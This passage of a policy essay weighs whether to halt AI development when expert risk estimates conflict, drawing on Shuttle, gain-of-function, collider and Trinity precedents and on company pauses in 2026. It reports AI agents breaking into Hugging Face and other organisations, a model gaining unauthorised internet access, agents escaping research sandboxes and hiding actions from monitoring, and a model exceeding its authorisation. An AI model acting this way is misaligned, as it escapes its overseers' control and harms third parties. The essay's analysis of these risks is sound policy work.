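One reply is that the belief that AI is 99.99% safe is also controversial, since reasonable experts who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or 50% reject it. If the state may not act on their estimates, it is hard to see why a company may act on the sceptic's when the possible loss falls on everyone. For this reason, the investor Ralston (2026), in *Stop!*, places the burden of proof on developers and tells them that humanity's future "is not yours to gamble with". He accepts that nobody knows for sure whether future models would take control, but he wants clear evidence of safety before anyone builds AI that rapidly improves itself.

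Continuing also imposes a risk on people who have not agreed to it. Someone who refuses to use AI would still die in a catastrophe that it caused. A principle that protects people from coercion on disputed grounds might protect her too.

If the principle covered both cases, it would forbid a halt because sceptics reject the reasons for it, and forbid continuing because worried people reject the reasons for that, so no government could obey it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need a reason to treat a state that restricts people differently from a state that lets some people endanger others. Liberal political theorists usually provide one, since they hold that a government needs more justification to coerce people than to refrain. But states also stop private individuals from endangering others, for example by banning unsafe aircraft. Defenders of the principle can answer that regulators know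 how aircraft fail, and that nobody has comparable evidence about an AI takeover. The argument then depends on how much evidence there is, which the experts also dispute.

Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, defends waiting for a different reason. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that government in a democratic society is "sort of meant to be reactive", because it is supposed to respond to the people's impulses. He believes this even though he thinks superintelligence is very likely in under 20 years and regards the use of AI in bioweapon research as a real threat. Governments cannot respond after an extinction, so his approach depends on smaller disasters happening first and on governments recognising them.

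There may already be such a warning. Christiano argues that when AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they followed almost the same steps that an attempted takeover would. He thinks they mainly lacked a tendency to see humans as obstacles and the ambition to take over completely. Someone who thinks AI agents could easily acquire both will see a reason for even a reactive government to respond, but a sceptic could think that acquiring them is the hard part.

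### Is a needless halt cheap?

Katja Grace, the lead author of AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers, thinks the burden of proof matters much less than how much worse one mistake would be than the other. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, published in November, Grace (2026) argues that the stakes of regulating AI too much are "minuscule" compared with those of regulating it too little. She adds that badly designed rules would very often just slow AI down by accident, which is a form of the less serious mistake.

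The example figures support her view that a wide range favours halting. A needless halt loses 1C, while a mistaken decision to continue forgoes 15.7C. If either the expert who estimates 50% or the one who estimates 0.01% must be right, the government should halt when it thinks the first has more than about a 6% chance of being right. Ralston would say that even 1C overstates the loss from a needless halt, because specialised systems such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, can deliver many of the benefits without general superintelligence.

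Her argument assumes that a halt would be temporary, which she defends separately. She thinks humanity is unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting AI development, because people probably won't forget about something so valuable. She compares the opposite view to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case he can never get warm again.

Even a small chance that a halt becomes permanent can change the calculation a great deal, though. Suppose a temporary halt costs C, and never developing advanced AI would cost 50C, half as much as a catastrophe. If a halt has a 5% chance of becoming permanent, its expected cost rises to 3.45C and the break-even probability of catastrophe rises from 3% to just over 10%. The expert who estimates 10% would then narrowly favour continuing, and only the expert who estimates 50% would still favour halting. Each additional percentage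 point in the chance of permanence raises the break-even probability by about 1.5 points.

wolajacy argues that the risk is far from small, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. On this account, AI progress depends on two forces: a huge increase in investment, and Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips. Investment depends on momentum and the mood of the markets, so a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a long period in which funders lose interest. Only Moore's law would remain.

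That suggests a long delay more than a permanent loss. If Moore's law doubled the computing power a given budget buys every two years, making up for a thousandfold fall in spending would take about 20 years. Many people alive today would die before the benefits arrived, which makes C much larger than for a halt of a few months.

*Conflicted on AI Politics* gives a more concrete objection to the idea that restrictions do little harm. It agrees with some opponents of AI about whether to speed up or slow down, but expresses unease about campaigns that stress only the drawbacks of change. Such campaigns have done harm by keeping people from building housing and nuclear power and from deploying genetically modified crops. The benefits of all three were well known, so a society may keep a restriction even when the public knows what it is missing. Grace could reply that opponents of housing were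 not trying to prevent extinction, so the harm from restricting it was far larger relative to what was at stake.

### How people react when experts conflict

Members of a panel who disagree can each give their own estimate, or they can jointly state that the probability is between 0.01% and 50%. If the lowest and highest estimates are the same as the ends of the joint range, a government applying the worst-case or Hurwicz rule would make the same choice in either case. Psychologists and economists have found that people respond differently to the two kinds of report.

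The psychologist Michael Smithson called this *conflict aversion* in a 1999 paper. His participants found two sources more credible when they agreed on a vague message than when they gave precise but conflicting messages, even when both pairs of messages carried equivalent information.

For *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance* (2007), Laure Cabantous asked 78 French actuaries to price insurance against various losses. They charged more when the probability of a loss was uncertain than when it was known, and more when the uncertainty came from conflicting estimates than when it came from an imprecise one. Cabantous and three colleagues found a more mixed pattern among American insurers in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (2011). The insurers tended to charge more for floods and hurricanes when experts disagreed than when experts agreed on a range, but they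 charged less for house fires.

An insurer, unlike a government deciding on a halt, has records of past losses and can raise its price when estimates conflict. Conflicting estimates will push officials towards a halt if they treat a disputed risk as a worse one, as the actuaries did. But if officials trust both sides less, as Smithson's participants did, they may set the estimates aside and let development continue by default.

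## What have decision-makers done when risk estimates diverged in other fields?

Officials and scientists have had to act on conflicting estimates of the risk of disaster before. NASA's managers and engineers gave estimates of the Space Shuttle's risk that differed by a factor of 1,000. In a dispute over laboratory-made influenza, the two sides' estimates differed by a factor of about 40 million. Physicists had to decide whether the first nuclear test, and later a particle collider, could destroy the planet. These cases show what kinds of evidence can settle such a dispute, but not how often the higher estimate is right, because they are famous partly for how they turned out.

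### The Space Shuttle

NASA lost the shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven on 28 January 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman recorded estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle that ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

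The high estimates came largely from counting past failures. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121, or about 1 in 25, had failed. That total included the first flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets. Careful inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle had two such rockets, which doubled the risk.

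NASA officials replied that Ullian's rockets carried no crew, and that the probability of success with a crew "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials also preferred engineering judgement to numerical probabilities, although the engineers disagreed with their judgement.

Estimates for the shuttle's main engines varied just as widely.

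| Who estimated | Chance that the main engines cause a failure |
|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Feynman made his own estimate from test records. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three of those failures in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one unexpected fault. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so he expected one such fault per engine every 500 missions. A shuttle had three engines but could survive some engine failures, so he put the risk from unknown faults at 1 in 500 or higher, with known faults adding to it.

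Managers also treated earlier successful flights as evidence of safety. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on some of those flights, in one case to a third of the seal's radius. In a test, a seal had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not expected any erosion. Similarly, a new bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

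The Challenger disaster happened on the shuttle program's 25th flight. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, there was a 79% chance that the first 24 flights would all succeed, so their success was almost no evidence for the managers' figure.

NASA grounded the shuttles until September 1988, redesigned the booster joints and flew 110 more missions, losing one shuttle, Columbia, in February 2003. The chance of at least one loss in 110 flights is 67% using the engineers' estimate and 0.1% using the managers'. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

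Feynman suggested that the managers may have given their figure to assure the government of success and keep NASA's funding, or may have sincerely believed it because they communicated so badly with their own engineers. *Feynman’s Challenger appendix*, a post on a personal blog, describes the same pattern in the Columbia accident, in which foam had broken off the fuel tank. It says that engineers recognised the danger both times and managers dismissed their evidence.

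Not all of NASA failed in this way. Feynman praised the team that checked the shuttle's software, where a separate group acted as a hostile customer and looked for errors. He found no gradual lowering of standards there.

### Influenza research

In 2011, Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. The researchers hoped to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic. Critics feared that an altered virus would escape and start one.

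In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It identified 18 projects that might qualify and asked researchers already funded for such work to stop voluntarily. The government had no agreed estimate of the risk and used the pause to commission one.

*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) supported the pause and gave an example of how to estimate the risk. American laboratories registered to handle dangerous pathogens had reported four accidental infections in 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second-highest grade of containment, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Modeled estimates of the chance that one infected worker starts a global outbreak ranged from 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives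 a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does this work.

They estimated between 2 million and 1.4 billion resulting deaths. The lower figure appears to be a mistake, because their inputs (24% of 7 billion people infected, 1% of them dying) give about 17 million. They listed reasons the estimate might be too high, such as better containment in the laboratories concerned, or too low, such as weaker safety rules in other countries.

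Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* in January 2015 that his laboratory would cause an infection that spread to others much less often than once in 33 billion years. The ethical analysis *Gain-of-Function Research* points out that both sides started from the same accident records. The table breaks down the gap between the two sides' estimates.

| Fouchier's change | How many times lower it makes the risk | Basis |
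|---|---|---|
| Count people with access instead of laboratories | 3.5 | His laboratory had 10, the average one 34 |
| Leave out infections by bacteria | 4 | None of the recorded infections was viral, so he assumed fewer than one |
| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 | Assumed |
| Vaccinated staff | 2.9 | Vaccine trials |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Drug trials |
| Treated workers shed less virus | 100 | Assumed, with supporting studies |
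| Quarantine | 100 | One contact at most instead of about 100 |
| Virus spreads less well in people than pandemic flu | 2 | Judgement, from ferret experiments |

The eight factors multiply to about 40 million. The two factors of 100 account for more than half of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, disputed nearly every row. An event that has not been seen in n trials could still have a true rate as high as about 3/n, so zero viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a rate of up to 0.15%, close to the 0.2% they had used. Counting everyone with access also understates the risk, because some of those people rarely enter the laboratory. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of actual work, or about one per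 100 full-time years, which is more than 600 times Fouchier's starting rate per person.

They called the factor of 10 arbitrary and thought that drugs and vaccines would cut shedding by a factor of five to eight. The recorded infection rate also came partly from workers who already had vaccines and drugs, so reducing it again for those protections counted them twice. In three recent accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff had sent out dangerous material that they believed was harmless, and quarantine in the original laboratory would not help in such a case.

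Several of Fouchier's factors also fail together, because drugs, treatment and quarantine all require someone to notice the exposure. If one infection in 20 goes unnoticed and none of the three measures helps in those cases, his estimated escape rate rises about 2,500-fold, to one in roughly 13 million years. That is still more than 10,000 times rarer than the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, but this seemingly minor assumption narrows the gap by about three orders of magnitude.

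Fouchier's claim that the viruses would spread poorly in people also weakened the case for his experiments. If ferret results are a poor guide to humans, the experiments are safer but also less useful for spotting dangerous strains. He declared that the European Union and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded his work. His interest does not show that his figures are wrong, but it is one reason Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people without a stake to direct the official assessment.

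The NIH hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to estimate the absolute risk of a laboratory accident. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, explain that their firm could supply only relative risks. Human error was the main source of risk, but almost nobody had measured how often laboratory workers make mistakes, so the firm borrowed error rates from nuclear power and aerospace. In its scenarios, the chance that a worker would mishandle the alarm after an exhaust fan failed was about 30 times the chance that the fan would fail, which weakens any estimate that relies mainly on equipment. Nobody knew how many high-containment laboratories the United States had, either.

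The relative results were still informative. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) found that making bird flu more transmissible between people could greatly increase the risk, and that no other change to bird flu increased it. A strain as contagious as a pandemic virus that also killed at least 5% of those infected would be more dangerous than any known natural strain. But no one could say whether the ferret viruses had reached that level, because a change in how a virus spreads among ferrets can't be converted into a rate of spread in a city. If someone used theft or sabotage to covertly infect a member of the public once every 50 to 200 years, that would add as much risk as all the accidents.

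*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, a later paper by outside authors, draws an absolute estimate from the firm's full report, a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in American research of this kind causes a pandemic. That range covers all the relevant American laboratories together, so it is lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's, but it is still far higher than Fouchier's.

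The assessment did not settle which of the two was right, and officials acted without an answer. NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), a draft from the government's biosecurity advisory board, starts from the finding that these experiments are not all alike. In December 2017, NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause after three years and two months. Officials would now review risky proposals before funding them. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that experts welcomed the change, though some thought it left important questions open, such as how to publish dangerous results responsibly.

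Policy has since tightened again. In 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend or review potentially dangerous projects, and a new policy followed in July 2026. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), it bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research" with any biological agent and sends borderline projects to an independent body. Simon Wain-Hobson, a longstanding critic of such work, reads the policy as prohibiting experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026). The policy also bars work on mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules, for which no accident record can exist.

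SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even supporters of tighter rules have doubts about the wording. In Huxiu's Chinese-language article *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), Lipsitch says the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. The same article reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 are still suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Officials have paused, resumed and banned risky pathogen research without an agreed estimate of the probability of harm.

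### Particle colliders

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York in 2000, some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself until it consumed the Earth. Nobody had ever seen a strangelet, so there were no past accidents from which to estimate the risk. Physicists instead used evidence from cosmic rays, fast nuclei from space that have been striking the Moon and other bodies for billions of years.

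The argument applies the same 3/n rule used for laboratory infections. If nature has carried out N comparable collisions without a disaster, the chance of disaster per collision is probably below 3/N, so a collider that produces n collisions has a total risk below 3n/N. If the Moon had absorbed a billion times as many comparable collisions as the collider will ever produce, its survival would put the risk below about three in a billion.

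It is hard to show that the natural collisions are comparable to those in a collider. Wit Busza and colleagues relied on the Moon's survival, but a cosmic ray hits a nucleus that is standing still, so any strangelet would move very fast and might break apart. In a collider, two nuclei meet head-on, and a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. Arnon Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that hit one another in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into stars and make them explode, and astronomers see too few exploding stars for that to happen often. Dar's team used this to derive the bound of two in a billion a year.

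According to the legal study *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the physicist Adrian Kent attacked that argument by pointing out that strangelets might survive longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years. They could then destroy the Earth if a collider made them here, but almost none made in space would last long enough to have a visible effect. The study adds that the flaws in the safety analyses do not show that the real risk was high.

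Kent's other objection would hold even if the bound was correct. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, he argues that the bounds are not small given what is at stake. With six billion people alive at the time, a risk of two in a billion a year comes to 12 expected deaths a year, which few regulators would accept from a physics experiment. The 12 deaths are an upper limit, and the true risk could be zero, but the laboratory had used the bound as a reason to proceed. Kent also complained that theoretical physicists and administrators had chosen the safety standard without involving the public or professional risk analysts.

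Before starting the more powerful Large Hadron Collider, the European laboratory CERN commissioned a new review from a group made up mostly of CERN physicists. The review, published in 2008, estimated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of the collider's whole programme on Earth about 100,000 times. By the 3/n rule, that would show only that the risk was below 0.003%, so the group also relied on the far larger number of cosmic-ray collisions with stars and other bodies.

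For strangelets, it had better evidence than anyone had in 1999. The New York collider had since produced years of data, and the particles came out in the proportions expected from an extremely hot source, in which a large clump of matter has almost no chance of forming. The new machine's collisions would be hotter still, so strangelets should be even less likely. The best evidence about the danger therefore came from running the machine people had feared. The Earth's survival since that machine started is much weaker evidence, because 20 safe years are almost as likely at a yearly risk of one in 1,000 as at one in a billion.

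### The Trinity test

In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists planning the atomic bomb, suggested that its heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air and release enough energy to spread the reaction around the world. Just before the Trinity test in July 1945, Enrico Fermi offered his colleagues a bet on whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and if so whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* retells the story and adds that Hans Bethe had already calculated that igniting the atmosphere was almost certainly impossible.

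Teller and his colleagues Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the full calculation in a Los Alamos report the following year. A fire can spread only if the heated air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy as radiation. They did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed a rate far higher than they thought likely. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest, a factor of about 1.6, at temperatures beyond the reach of any bomb then planned, and a further kind of energy loss would widen it there. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

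The Los Alamos report's caution was reasonable, since the same laboratory later missed a reaction in the Castle Bravo bomb. But an error in the expected fusion rate could hardly have changed the report's conclusion, because the calculation already used a worst-case rate. Countries later exploded hundreds of bombs in the atmosphere, some thousands of times more powerful than Trinity.

The project may also have had an explicit limit on acceptable risk. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, who had directed part of the work, would have stopped it if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Bethe later objected that there had never been any such chance. If Buck's account is right, Compton set the limit before he knew how large the risk was.

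### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

The table compares the evidence in the four cases with the evidence about AI.

| Case | Could theory give an answer? | Record of comparable events | Source of the low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | No | Thousands of rocket flights | NASA managers |
| Influenza | No | A few laboratory infections | A researcher doing the experiments |
| Colliders | Partly | Cosmic-ray collisions | Physicists, many of them at the laboratories |
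| Trinity | Yes | None | The bomb's designers |
| AI | No | None for catastrophes | Superforecasters and other sceptics |

In all four earlier cases, the low estimate came from people who wanted to go ahead or worked closely with those who did. The bomb's designers were right and NASA's managers were wrong, and their methods explain this better than their interests do. The Los Alamos calculation listed every assumption, which made it easy for other physicists to check, and the uncertain assumptions were chosen to exaggerate the danger. NASA's managers had no comparable method behind their estimate of 1 in 100,000.

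Institutional interest explains less of the disagreement about AI than about the shuttle. The superforecasters of 2022 had no AI project to protect. Hubinger at Anthropic is like the shuttle engineers in that he worries about the technology he works on, but the engineers could cite 121 failed rockets as evidence.

No theory of AI supports a safety argument the way radiation losses did for the Trinity test. A developer can make a similar argument for a weak system by showing that it fails at a dangerous task even with generous help. Once a system can do the task, the developer must instead show that it won't, which is what the experts dispute.

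The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is something like AI's version of the shuttle's eroded seals. By Feynman's reasoning, we can't infer a safety margin from the fact that it caused no catastrophe. But the comparison is incomplete, because engineers understood how a failed seal could destroy a shuttle, while experts disagree about whether escaped agents could ever lead to extinction.

The influenza dispute is the closest match because influenza and AI risk estimates both multiply a series of uncertain steps, several of which depend on whether people notice a problem and respond well. Gryphon could not give the absolute risk, but it could identify which changes to a virus increased it. Analysts might do the same for AI by comparing, for example, the risk of training a more capable autonomous agent with the risk of continuing to use an existing image classifier.

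Ritterson and Casagrande wanted laboratories to report their mistakes and near misses to a national database, as airlines do. In 1974 an airliner crashed near Washington, killing 92 people, weeks after another airline had narrowly avoided the same accident and warned only its own pilots. The United States then set up a system that lets people report problems without being punished. Airline accident rates have since fallen by about two thirds, although other improvements may explain part of that. A similar record for AI would show how often systems get past their controls and how quickly staff notice, but it could not show how often a loss of control leads to catastrophe.

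## Can a halt be decided without settling which experts are right?

The US government stopped funding risky influenza experiments in 2014 before it had an agreed estimate of the danger, and AI companies interrupted their own training several times in 2026 without one. A decision-maker who can't tell which experts are right about AI can look for a halt that people at both ends of the range of estimates would accept, get them to agree beforehand on what evidence would justify one, or stop briefly to find out more.

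### Measures that both sides accept

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor urge governments to adopt policies that fit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute suggests funding research on AI risks, protecting whistleblowers, building early-warning systems and making companies report harmful incidents. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.01% can support these measures because they help against fraud and cyberattacks, while someone who puts it at 50% can support them because they might reveal a loss of control sooner.

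Narayanan and Kapoor don't include halts among the policies they recommend. They think restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A reader who commented on their 2024 essay replied that if forecasts are so unreliable, nobody can be confident of that either, and that a policy meant for a range of estimates should also help if the risk is high. Incident reports alone would not satisfy an expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50%.

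They also doubt that compromise would work. Limiting the number of companies that can build powerful AI might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate the market. Encouraging open models would spread power more widely but make a superintelligence harder to control.

The break-even formula shows what would make a halt worthwhile by everyone's estimate. Let b be the value of any benefits unrelated to catastrophe, such as fewer cyberattacks. The halt is then worthwhile when C − b < rpL. Under the assumptions behind the 3% break-even, the five members of the example panel would need b to cover very different shares of C.

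| Expert's probability | Share of the halt's cost that other benefits must cover |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.7% |
| 0.1% | 96.7% |
| 1% | 66.7% |
| 10% or 50% | none |

For all five to accept a halt, its benefits other than reducing catastrophic risk must therefore nearly outweigh its drawbacks. A company's decision to stop training because its agents have been breaking into other people's computers could meet that standard, since the break-ins harm strangers and expose the company to lawsuits. A national ban on large training runs probably could not meet it.

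Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to government halts also depends on the form a halt takes. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they list three features that make an intervention "extraordinary": it acts on harms that have not happened yet, it restricts people who would not cause the harm directly, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. An emergency order against all frontier training would have all three, while a law that let a regulator stop a particular system after it had attacked someone would have few of them. They also rank voluntary testing before release as fairly mild.

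In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a long worldwide halt. They argue that it would also reduce the danger of war, mass unemployment and misuse, so people who are not worried about AI takeover might support it. But those people might want a different halt. Someone worried about jobs would restrict the use of existing systems, which Scher and colleagues want to keep available, and might not care about training runs.

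### Agreeing on a trigger in advance

People who disagree about the risk today can still agree on an observation that would start a halt. The cruxes from the 2023 debate suggest some candidates, such as an AI system that evades shutdown outside a controlled environment. Other cruxes make poor triggers; for example, nobody can safely observe how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone.

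A trigger can help both sides even if neither changes its mind. In the earlier example, a sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned person puts it at 25%. Suppose the sceptic sees a 20% chance that AI will pass some test for dangerous capabilities by 2030, and the concerned person sees a 60% chance. A pass would raise the sceptic's estimate of the risk to 0.3% and the concerned person's to 30%. The table uses each person's own estimates to show the expected result of each policy compared with never halting.

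| Policy | Sceptic | Concerned person |
|---|---|---|
| Halt now | loses 0.97C | gains 7.3C |
| Halt only if AI passes the test | loses 0.18C | gains 5.4C |

The sceptic expects to lose less than a fifth as much from the trigger as from an immediate halt, because he doesn't expect AI to pass the test. The concerned person thinks it will pass, so she keeps about three quarters of the gain she expects from an immediate halt. This assumes that a halt after the test would remove the same third of the risk as a halt today. If AI became dangerous before it passed, or so soon afterwards that nobody had time to act, the trigger would be worth much less to her.

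The agreement also has to bind the sceptic. At 0.3%, he would still think the halt a waste when the time came, and he would have an incentive to argue that the test had not been passed. To persuade him that the halt was worthwhile, with a break-even probability of 3%, the observation would need to be about 31 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not.

A trigger for a halt is hard to word clearly. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful, unlike forecasts of extinction, but they warn about ambiguous definitions. When they wrote in 2024, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The question defined this as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast, but thought the definition was so weak that the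 answer meant little for policy. A narrow trigger can be met without showing much about the danger, and people are likely to dispute whether a broader one has been met.

Dario Amodei has proposed triggers of this kind for American law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language news report, an agency would set capability thresholds and could block the training or use of any model that crossed one without matching improvements in safety. A much more capable model would also trigger an automatic wait of 60 to 90 days before its developer could use it to advance the next frontier models. Amodei does not propose values for the thresholds. The agency would face the original disagreement when setting them, because an expert who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% would want a threshold near today's best models, while one who puts it at 0.1% would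 want it far above them.

### What a short pause can buy

A decision-maker who is unsure whom to believe may gain more from running a test first than from deciding immediately. The official who split her confidence 90 to 10 between the sceptics' 0.1% and the concerned group's 25% had a pooled estimate of 2.6%, so with a 3% break-even she would let development continue. A short pause would let her run a test before deciding.

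A test that showed for certain which view was right would have a 90% chance of leaving her decision unchanged and a 10% chance of showing that the risk was 25%. In the second case, a halt would save ⅓ × 25C − C, or 7.3C, so the test is worth 10% of that, 0.73C. If C is the cost of a one-year halt and costs grow in proportion to time, she should accept a pause of up to nine months to get the answer.

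Real tests are less reliable. The table gives the value of weaker ones.

| Chance of an alarming result if the concerned view is right | Chance if the sceptical view is right | Value of the test | Longest pause worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.73C | 9 months |
| 60% | 20% | 0.27C | 3 months |
| 50% | 40% | 0.02C | 1 week |

In the second row, an alarming result raises her confidence in the concerned view from 10% to 25% and her pooled estimate to 6.3%, so she halts. A reassuring result lowers the estimate to 1.4%, and she continues. This works even if both camps keep their old estimates, because she learns from which of them predicted the result better.

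The test has no value to people who would make the same choice after either result, such as the sceptic at 0.1%, who would continue, and the concerned person at 25%, who would halt. The official gains most from it when her estimate is close to the break-even point, where a perfect test would be worth about 0.85C.

She might also be able to run the test without a pause. Stopping is worthwhile only if the developer would otherwise reach the dangerous stage before the result arrived, or if the test needs the staff and computers that training would use. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 for a related reason. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks current models would teach them a great deal, and that an extra year or two of study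 before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

### Limited and reversible halts

A government or company can also choose a halt that is small enough to undo. If the halt was a mistake, the developer can resume training, whereas a catastrophe can't be reversed. But a short halt also removes less of the risk, so it is not automatically a good choice just because it does little harm.

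If the cost of a halt is proportional to its length, a six-week halt costs about 0.115 times as much as a year's halt. With a catastrophe still 100 times as bad as a year's halt, the expert who puts the risk at 50% should accept six weeks if that removes more than 0.2% of the risk, and the expert at 10% should accept if it removes more than 1.2%. The expert at 1%, who rejected the longer halt, should accept this one if it removes more than 11.5%. The experts at 0.1% and 0.01% should refuse even if six weeks removed the entire risk, unless the halt had large enough other benefits.

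The work done during the six weeks therefore matters more than the length of the halt. A developer that resumes with the same methods has only postponed the danger, but one that finds and fixes the fault that would have let its model escape could remove a large share of the risk in days.

Some effects of a short halt are also irreversible. A rival may overtake the developer, and staff may leave. A fixed end date limits these losses and makes the halt less likely to become permanent, but the date can arrive before the safety work is finished.

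### What made companies pause in 2026

OpenAI's first pause that summer followed its announcement on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. It stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 18 August it announced a wider slowdown, citing the evidence about Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

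OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on models close to release, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It paused because of evidence that Astra might be dangerous. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. It responded by limiting access, and two days later began releasing the model to selected customers, with its strongest cyber abilities restricted.

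The next pause came in September, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

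Those 11 days resembled the pause in the official's example, since OpenAI stopped, ran a test and used the result. But the test measured whether agents could escape, and experts who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and at 25% could both have predicted that they would. Outsiders could not fully check the repairs. In an earlier review, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times.

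In late September, OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

Anthropic paused some of its work months after weakening its commitment to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company's February policy dropped a pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over competitors. In July, it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the end of August the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused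 its riskier training environments for several weeks.

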